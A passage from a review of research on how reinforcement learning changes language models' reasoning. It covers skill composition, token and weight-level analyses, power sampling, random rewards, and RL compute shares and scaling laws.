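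The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and was about as good for single operations. The same asymmetry appeared in two other models and in a small test in which models had to call several software functions to answer one request.

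Both kinds of RL ran for the same number of steps, but the model trained on sequences got more practice because each sequence uses several operations. The extra practice can't explain the whole difference. In the hardest tasks, which require combining results from separate branches, every version of the model was almost perfect on single operations, yet the one that had practiced them separately scored nearly zero on longer composed problems.

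He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with an inequality:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single operations

Here C measures how well the single-operation training covers the situations that arise in the whole task. C is at least T for a task with T steps, so with a 1% error rate and 30 steps, the best possible guarantee is a failure rate of at most 30%. If some situation is ten times as common in whole tasks as in the single-operation training, C can reach 300, and the guarantee becomes meaningless because the bound exceeds 100%. Conversely, a model that usually completes whole tasks must usually get their first step right, so success on whole tasks does guarantee a low error rate on similar single operations.

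In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics. They generated problems from 40 templates and ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1,000 training problems for each test. In one test, the model practiced finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. RL brought no improvement on the combined problem, which was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Most other pairings gained a few points at best, though one gained 15.

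The table brings these experiments together.

| Experiment | Composed examples before RL | Problems in RL | Effect on composed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None in fine-tuning | Single functions | Almost none |
| Yuan and colleagues | None in fine-tuning | Pairs of functions | Large, including on deeper nesting |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None in fine-tuning | Chains of 3–5 parts | None |
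| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two-part chains | Chains of 3–5 parts | Large |
| He and colleagues | Unknown | Single operations | Small or none |
| He and colleagues | Unknown | Sequences of operations | Large |
| *OMEGA* | Unknown | Separate skills | Usually small or none |

Practice on separate skills rarely taught a model to combine them. RL on composed problems worked in every case except one, where the model had seen no composed examples and the RL problems had at least three parts.

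### Unseen solution shapes

A model may do well on longer problems by repeating one procedure more times. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, wanted to distinguish this from the ability to combine known operations in a new arrangement. They used Countdown because every solution is an arithmetic expression with a definite shape. For instance, 9/3 + 1 and 8/2 + 5 both have the shape A/B + C.

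Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO on puzzles of three and four numbers also improved at longer puzzles. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number ones.

To test new arrangements, Park and colleagues removed the shape A/B + C and all its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D, from the training data. The model still learned to produce these shapes and use them correctly, starting with the three-number version. The base model sometimes wrote expressions with these shapes, but very rarely for the puzzles that needed them, even with a sampling budget 512 times that of training. RL therefore seems to have taught the model when to use a shape it could already write.

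Some shapes were harder than others of the same length. After RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers of the form (A ∘ B)/(C ∘ D), where ∘ is any operation, were correct 88% of the time. Its answers that divided one number by an expression containing three, such as A/(B − C/D), were correct 61% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that these are harder because the model has to commit to the division before working out the complicated denominator. The gap was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 91% and 80%.

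### Problems that need a different method

*OMEGA* also includes problems on which the method practiced in training fails. In one set, the training problems ask for the roots of polynomials that the model can factor after trying a list of likely fractions. The test includes x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4, which has no rational roots and calls for a substitution that turns it into a quadratic equation.

Sun and colleagues found that RL greatly improved accuracy on the familiar problems but left it near zero on most problems that needed a new method. Accuracy rose noticeably on only one kind of these, by 10 points, and there the model still used the old method on variants where it happened to work. On problems about the rank of a matrix, RL raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind and lowered it from 70% to 40% on the unfamiliar kind. The drop may be another case of spillover between problems.

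None of the training problems required the new methods, so this experiment never rewarded them. It shows that practice with one method doesn't lead a model to invent another. RL on the unfamiliar problems might have had a different result, although a model that never solves them would need partial credit or easier versions, as in the Manufactoria experiments. The experiment also used a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 training problems, far less than developers use for their strongest models.

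### New shortcuts in a fully known language

Abdulsalam and colleagues went further by choosing all the pretraining data and checking every step the model took. They invented a language of 20 letters with rules for replacing a letter with a short string, such as b with dff. A contraction turns dff back into b. They pretrained a small transformer on random chains of these steps. In RL, the model received a long string and had to contract it to a target letter. The reward depended only on the format of the steps and the final letter.

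Each answer could have at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, a step-by-step solution didn't fit within this limit, so the model needed shortcuts that combine steps. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, then bae can contract to a in one step. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 problems, so its average success rate was below about one in 11,000. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Early in RL, its successful answers consisted mostly of single steps. Valid shortcuts became common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500. The model also reused shortcuts from earlier problems on later ones.

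The token limit sharpens the contrast, because with more tokens the pretrained model might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. But the shortcuts can't be copies from the pretraining data, so of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can create new behaviors.

The model seems to have found them by making rewrites that it had never seen, some of which turned out to be valid. Rejection fine-tuning produced even more unfamiliar rewrites than RL did, but most were wrong. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to the failed attempts, which GRPO uses and rejection fine-tuning throws away. For a given problem, GRPO makes a type of step more likely if

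share of successes containing it − share of failures containing it

is positive. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a faulty rewrite appears in one of the successes and in all six failures. The difference is 50% − 100%, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning keeps only the two successes and trains the model to imitate both, including the faulty rewrite. This may also help explain why Yuan and colleagues found RL so much better than rejection fine-tuning.

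The researchers then gave Qwen3-4B a similar task, simplifying logical circuits whose gates had made-up names. They first fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time. On 160 circuits that were too long for this method, the fine-tuned model rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 57 of them within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that RL had never required. However, Qwen may well have learned to simplify logical expressions in pretraining, an uncertainty that the experiment with the invented language avoids.

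### Conditions for amplifying, extending and composing

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the difficulty of RL problems relative to the known range of difficulty in pretraining. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

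RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on test problems within the pretraining range, regardless of which problems were used for RL. On harder test problems, RL consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points, when it used tasks with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally but not reliably. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or much too hard. Zhang and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier findings, because Yue and colleagues tested math and code that pretraining already covered well, while the studies that found new abilities used tasks that pretraining had barely covered.

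Taken with the composition experiments, this suggests when to expect each outcome:

- RL mostly *amplifies* when the model can already solve nearly all of the test problems within the sampling budget, or when training rewards only methods it already uses well.
- RL *extends* a known method to longer problems when the training problems are somewhat harder than those the model has mastered, but not so hard that it never succeeds.
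- RL *composes* skills when the model already has them, the training problems require them together, and some attempts succeed. Earlier examples, easy combinations or partial credit can all supply those first successes.

RL can extend a skill to a new setting even when little of the pretraining data comes from that setting. Zhang and colleagues wrote problems with the same underlying arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data included problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

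One percent of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million tokens, and the experiment can't show whether the percentage or the absolute amount matters. The difference is important for large models, whose pretraining data may contain that much text on a subject that makes up only 0.001% of the total.

The arrangement of the data can matter as much as the amount. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two versions of their pretraining data with about the same share of contractions. RL produced many more shortcuts when the contractions often followed one another than when they were more scattered. The model apparently needed practice carrying out several contractions in a row during pretraining before RL could compress them.

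Developers can also supply this kind of practice between pretraining and RL. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between RL and midtraining, a stage of supervised learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using most of the compute for midtraining and a little for RL gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems of that length. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage included, a larger share of RL worked better, and combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8%.

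## What changes inside the model and how little training it takes

Choosing all of the pretraining data is practical only for small models, so researchers who study larger ones rely on indirect evidence. Some compare a model's token choices, internal activity or weights before and after RL. Others try to match RL's results with much less training, or with none. Both kinds of study mostly find that RL makes small changes, and many conclude that the base model already had the abilities. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a small change to a model can have a large effect on what it writes.

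### A few changed tokens

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL, one using DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other using SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe based on GRPO. For each token in the trained models' answers to AIME problems, they compared the next-token probabilities from the models before and after RL. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions after DAPO and more than 98% after SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed them at far more positions.

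Where the probabilities changed, RL mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

Meng and colleagues tested whether these few positions explain the gains. They had one model write the answer but took the token from the other wherever the two models' probabilities differed strongly. The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

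| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy without and with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 26% → under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% → under 8.5% |

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B. GRPO had raised the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model then wrote new answers but took the trained model's token wherever their first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. These answers were 18.4% accurate and averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's usual length and close to the trained model's.

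Part of the gain came from opening answers with "Alright", as the trained model did. Forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The later replacements were harder to imitate. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2% changed a number. Some put "Wait" where the base model would have written "So", but a rule that forced "Wait" at certain section headings cut accuracy to 4.5%. RL seems to have improved how the model chooses tokens in context, which a fixed rule can't reproduce.

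The mixed answers also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, while the base and trained models each solved about 61.5%. It may therefore be possible to get much of RL's accuracy gain without the loss of variety that often comes with it.

The share of swapped tokens understates how much the trained model contributes. That model processes the whole answer so far at every position, and swapping 4% of the tokens in a 6,000-token answer means about 240 replacements. An expert who corrected one word in 25 of a student's proof could supply all of the mathematics. The trained model probably doesn't contribute that much here, because most of the replacements look stylistic, but the small percentage alone doesn't rule it out.

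Small changes also multiply over a long answer, as they did in the 100-step example. Suppose RL raises the probability of a particular token from 30% to 90% at each of 38 positions. An answer with all 38 tokens becomes 3^38, or about 10^18, times as likely. Reordering the base model's top few choices can therefore produce a long answer that the base model would almost never write. The base model might still solve the problem in different words, though, as with the agents that Zhu and colleagues trained.

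Reinforcement learning rarely promotes unlikely tokens, but these promotions may matter disproportionately. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, other things being equal, the size of an update to a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Sampling a token with a probability of 5% therefore produces an update 95 times as large as sampling one with a probability of 99%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved much less from DAPO training when the researchers excluded the least likely tokens from its rollouts by using a top-p value of 0.95. Yue and colleagues also excluded such tokens when they sampled from base models.

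### Features and attention heads

Other studies look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of the small open model OLMo-2-1B from an RLVR run. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions to grade-school problems, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the activations at a later step of the solution whether an earlier step contained an error.

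Bangera and Gupta scored the probe by how often it ranked a flawed solution above a sound one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the added-3 errors, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 checkpoints, and the scores for two other kinds of error were similarly flat. They also tested whether a second probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

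However, the model improved only slightly in this run, so there was little change to detect. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RL, so the study missed any earlier changes. The study is good evidence that a model can improve slightly without representing errors more clearly, but it doesn't show what happens when RL teaches a model to solve problems it used to fail.

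*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion about a GRPO run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, arguing that RL built features the base model lacked. It identifies these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers interpret each feature by looking for a pattern in the text that activates it. Of 24,576 features, the paper singles out 13 whose "reasoning score" was near zero early in training and rose steadily. One responds to "we can write" before a new equation, and another to openings such as "Identify the condition".

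The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds:

- The earliest checkpoint came from step 2 of RL, so the paper did not measure the base model itself.
- The autoencoder learned its features from the final RL-trained model and may describe earlier versions poorly.
- The score measures how much more strongly a feature responds to reasoning words than to other words. A feature that responds equally to both would score near zero without being absent.
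- Several of the features follow stock phrases, including "The final answer is", so a rising score may partly reflect a change in style.

New features also don't imply new abilities. Training only on problems that the starting model had failed eight times produced 35 features that didn't emerge with easier problems. Medium-difficulty problems produced only four such features. Yet training on the hard problems raised the model's average score on five math benchmarks only from 30.9% to 31.9%, while training on the medium ones raised it to 38.1%.

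Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. For each model, they identified a circuit, the set of components that most affected its answers to certain problems. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B added many emergent heads, and most of them stayed in the circuit. With GRPO on the same data, a few heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and few remained at the end. GRPO added many more heads in a small Llama model, so the pattern may depend on the starting model.

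The base model already has the emergent heads but doesn't rely on them for the task, and Park, Jeong and Kang interpret the GRPO results as better use of existing pathways. The link between these heads and reasoning is also weak. When the researchers switched off several emergent heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, its AIME 2024 score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of intervention raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

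### A straight line through the weights

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, found that RL changes a model's weights in a surprisingly regular way. They ran GRPO on three Qwen models for 500 steps, using competition problems from the MATH dataset, and saved the weights after every step. They then approximated each block of weights at step t as

weights(t) ≈ starting weights + c(t) × v

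where v is one fixed direction for the whole run and c(t) is the distance traveled along it. The distance grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, and models rebuilt from this formula kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

Their method, RELEX, estimates v from the first 15–20% of the run, fits a straight line to c(t), and extends that line to the end of the run. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test problems.

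| Model | Before RL | After 500 steps of GRPO | RELEX | Steps RELEX used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 20% |

Much of the gain probably comes early in training. For the smallest model, RELEX's estimate of the weights at step 100 already scored 67.8%, and extending the line to step 500 added less than four points. Extending the line too far can sharply lower a model's score. When RELEX used the first 50 steps of the Qwen3-8B run, its estimate for step 400 scored 86.2%, but its estimate for step 1,000 scored 22.7%.

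Wei and colleagues call the weight changes "rank-1", meaning that training moved each block of weights in roughly a straight line. The direction of that line can be extremely complicated, because it has one entry for every weight in the block, often millions of them. A run that taught a model an entirely new skill could also follow a straight line. Wei and colleagues tested only GRPO on Qwen models in mathematics, and before training, the models already solved about half to three-quarters of the test problems on the first attempt.

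The number of weights that RL needs to adjust is a better guide to how much it adds. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites work by Morris and colleagues (2026), who taught a model to reason about math problems by updating only 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters store 208 bits, as much as 26 characters of plain text. A method for solving math problems wouldn't fit in that space, so the base model must have supplied nearly all of it. But the instruction "check each step carefully" would fit, and it could affect every answer the model writes. A change that small could also alter a disposition, such as how cautious the model is.

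### Sampling and guessing instead of training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefits of RL from a base model without changing its weights. Their method, power sampling, draws each complete answer y with probability

target(y) = p(y)^α / Z

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the answer, α is greater than 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

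Power sampling's target distribution is the optimal solution to KL-penalized RL when the reward is log p(y) and β is 1/(α − 1). Power sampling therefore shows how well a model could perform if training rewarded likely answers instead of correct ones.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that power sampling favors tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many less likely ones. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and then picks one of ten equally likely continuations. The other 40% of the time, it starts with B and always continues the same way. If the first token's probabilities are raised to the fourth power, the model chooses A 84% of the time. If the probabilities of whole answers are raised to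 the fourth power instead, it chooses B more than 99% of the time, because B's one answer has a probability of 40% and each of A's ten answers has a probability of only 6%.

No one can list every possible answer to calculate Z, so Karan and Du approximate the target. Their program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. This is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times as fast with similar accuracy.

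Karan and Du report that power sampling matches a leading RL method on single attempts and sometimes beats it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested power sampling with α = 4 on other models and found much smaller gains in single-attempt scores.

| Test and base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
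| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of RL's gain. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain and raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors likely text may favor repetition too. The answers also had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and power sampling might do better with a higher one. Still, these results suggest that favoring likely text helps on problems a model often solves but is a poor substitute for a correctness reward on harder ones.

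Sparse token changes are hard to interpret because they can also arise without any training. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds that power sampling, which requires no training, targets a distribution that differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the base model is uncertain.

Gan and Isola made thousands of copies of a model, added random noise to the weights of each, and tested the copies on a small set of training problems. They kept the best 50 and combined their answers to each new problem by voting. With the same training compute, this method matched or beat PPO (an older RL algorithm) and GRPO in most of their tests, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It did little for very small models and almost nothing for models without pretraining. Gan and Isola conclude that many different small changes to a large pretrained model's weights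 would each make it better at particular tasks.

Much of the advantage came from voting, since the main comparison gave the RL-trained models only one answer each. With 50 votes, PPO and GRPO reached about 79% on Countdown, the number puzzle, while a run with 2,000 random guesses reached 70%. On grade-school math problems, part of the gain also came from formatting. Fixing answers in the wrong format added 19.0 points, and solving problems the original model had got wrong added 12.3. Gan and Isola leave open how far this method can take a model beyond its original abilities, and note that the gains level off as the number of guesses grows.

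Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but challenged the explanation. They left the weights alone and added a random bias to the scores the model gives possible next tokens. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the weights. Varied answers, selection and voting can therefore explain most of the gains, even if there are no better models near the original weights. Either way, methods that teach a model nothing about how to solve a problem can raise its benchmark scores considerably.

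### Random and incorrect rewards

RL can raise scores even when the reward contains no useful information. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when the reward depended only on format or favored wrong answers.

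*Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. It describes three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. A common setting caps an increase at 20% of the previous value. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the cap at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never does, because it would have to rise above 100%. Random rewards can therefore favor what the model already does most often. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in code, which tends to work well.

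Another explanation is that the model had memorized the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that couldn't have been in the training data, only correct rewards brought stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that uninformative rewards lead the model to recall memorized answers.

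Other researchers argue that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that random rewards can also improve stronger models from other families. Prompts complicate the comparison. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that changing the prompt format can substantially change Qwen-Math models' scores before RL.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides further evidence that the effect depends on more than the reward. It trained OLMo 2 checkpoints with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a math problem. An instruction can bring out useful behavior that random updates then happen to reinforce.

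The dispute undermines some of the less demanding substitutes for RL more than others. Memorization could have inflated the gain from random rewards on MATH-500, and perhaps RELEX's MATH scores for the smallest Qwen model. It is less likely to explain gains on newly generated puzzles. Running the same training with random rewards would show how much of a gain depends on correct feedback.

Abdulsalam and colleagues' invented string-rewriting language would be a harder test for these methods, because the pretraining data contained none of the shortcuts that RL later produced. If power sampling or random weight changes also produced valid shortcuts, the case that RL created them would be much weaker. If only RL with correct rewards produced them, the other methods' success on familiar math problems would be weak evidence about what RL can teach.

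## The balance of pretraining and reinforcement learning compute

In most experiments so far, RL used far less compute than pretraining. If RL changed the models little because it used so little compute, the findings may not hold for models trained with much more RL. Developers have been quickly increasing RL's share of training compute, although few publish exact figures.

### How large the share is

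Developers measure compute in GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) or in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. DeepSeek (2024) reports 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining DeepSeek-V3 and 5,000 for fine-tuning and RL, or about 0.2% as much. Those 5,000 hours exclude the RL training of the R1 models, from which V3 acquired part of its reasoning ability. For R1-Zero, the version that went straight from pretraining to RL, that training took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put this at 3.75% of the pretraining compute.

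Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives a much higher estimate for R1's RL, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of pretraining compute, assuming the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. Its estimated cost of $1 million would pay for 500,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, five times the figure for R1-Zero. R1 and R1-Zero are different models, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from DeepSeek's own paper.

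Some models reason well after very little RL. Epoch AI estimates that RL used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% as much for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But both were first trained on solutions written by other reasoning models, so they also benefited from the RL used to train those models.

At the other extreme, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute of earlier runs. If RL and pretraining used equal amounts of compute, RL would account for half the total, but xAI gives no exact number. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports a tenfold increase over Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed ten times as much RL compute as any rival model, which outsiders can't check because most rivals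 don't publish their figures.

DeepSeek (2025) reports that training after pretraining used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining for DeepSeek-V3.2. That training included RL on separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and four other areas. The specialist models then generated training data for the final model, which had its own RL stage.

The highest published shares are for models from Cursor, a coding tool company that builds on other developers' base models. Digital Applied, a secondary source, reports that Composer 1.5 used more compute after pretraining than during it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85% of that model's compute went into "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is the pretraining of the open base model, Cursor's own training used nearly six times as much compute. However, the 85% includes further training on code as well as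 RL, and Cursor has an unusual reason to spend so little of the total on pretraining, because it specializes a model that another developer pretrained.

| Model | What the figure covers | Compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Fine-tuning and RL | 0.2% | Reported by DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | RL | 3.75% | DeepSeek's figure, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
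| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | RL | About 20% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | RL | Under 1% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | RL | Under 0.01% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 (2025) | RL | "Pretraining scale" | Statement by xAI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | All training after pretraining | Over 10% | Reported by DeepSeek |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | All training after pretraining | Over 100% | Secondary report by Digital Applied |
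| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Further training on code, and RL | About 570% | Calculated from Cursor's 85% |

These figures don't cover the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that lead in late 2026. Epoch AI inferred from an OpenAI chart that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. In 2025 it forecast that if such jumps continued every three to five months, RL compute would match that of the largest training runs by 2026 and then grow more slowly, about fourfold a year. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training alone. If this is right, RL can bring large gains without new pretraining, though those gains could still come from making existing abilities more reliable.

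RL can also take up a large share of compute without accounting for a large share of what the model learned. In pretraining, every token provides a target to predict, while in RLVR, a 10,000-token answer may receive a single pass or fail. According to Epoch AI, Phi-4-reasoning's RL run had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem, for a total of 46,080 attempts. If each reward was pass or fail, all the rewards would fit in less than 6 kilobytes. We therefore can't tell from compute shares alone whether RL overrides what a model learned in pretraining, including its horizon prior.

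### How scores grow with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how a model's score depends on the compute spent on RL. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

score(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far, R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 20% of the gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

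The scores are average first-attempt accuracy on 1,000 math problems held out from training. In the longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores for the rest of the run.

The ceiling A depends heavily on the training recipe, not only on the base model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. This change reduced rounding errors, which have nothing to do with what the model learned in pretraining, so the lower ceiling can't have been the base model's limit. Larger batches and a longer maximum answer also raised the ceiling. Other choices, such as how to normalize the rewards, mostly changed how quickly the model approached it.

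RL results also depend on the starting model. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed it using a sixth of the RL compute.

The ceiling also doesn't distinguish reweighting from creation, because it is an average. A score of 0.61 could mean a model solves 61% of the problems every time and never solves the rest, or it solves every problem 61% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model would still score 61% and the second would score almost 100%.

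Many runs stop long before the curve flattens. In that range, each tenfold increase in RL compute often adds the same number of points. Microsoft AI (2026) describes sustained gains of this kind for MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that the sigmoid and this simpler rule both fit its data almost perfectly. Both reliably predicted results in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but their predictions for coding and planning were less consistent. The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains don't rule out a ceiling at higher compute.

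Even without a ceiling, gains under the simpler rule soon require very large increases in RL compute. *How well does RL scale* estimates that increasing RL compute tenfold helps a model as much as tripling the compute it uses to answer questions. Matching a hundredfold increase in answering compute would therefore take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

### Pretraining and RL together in chess

Khatri and colleagues started from models that others had pretrained. Shen and colleagues varied the pretraining as well, which is practical in chess because small models can play reasonably well.

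Their models go through the three stages of the usual pipeline:

1. In pretraining, they learn to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. The full collection contains 54 billion tokens, with four tokens per move.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, they learn to reason in moves instead of words. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model proposes several ways the game could continue. The model in training learns to write these out and then commit to the best of them, which a chess engine can identify.
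3. In RL, they make eight attempts at each puzzle, and GRPO rewards only complete solutions.

The researchers removed from the pretraining data every game that reached a position used in the later stages. They pretrained models of ten sizes but ran the main RL experiments on only four, with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Starting from different amounts of pretraining gave them 36 combinations, which they summarized in a joint scaling law:

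Shen and colleagues' predicted score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in human games it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10^20 FLOP. The term f(L) is the first-attempt score when C equals C_ref, and it rises as the loss falls. The term g(N, T) is the number of points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to that score.

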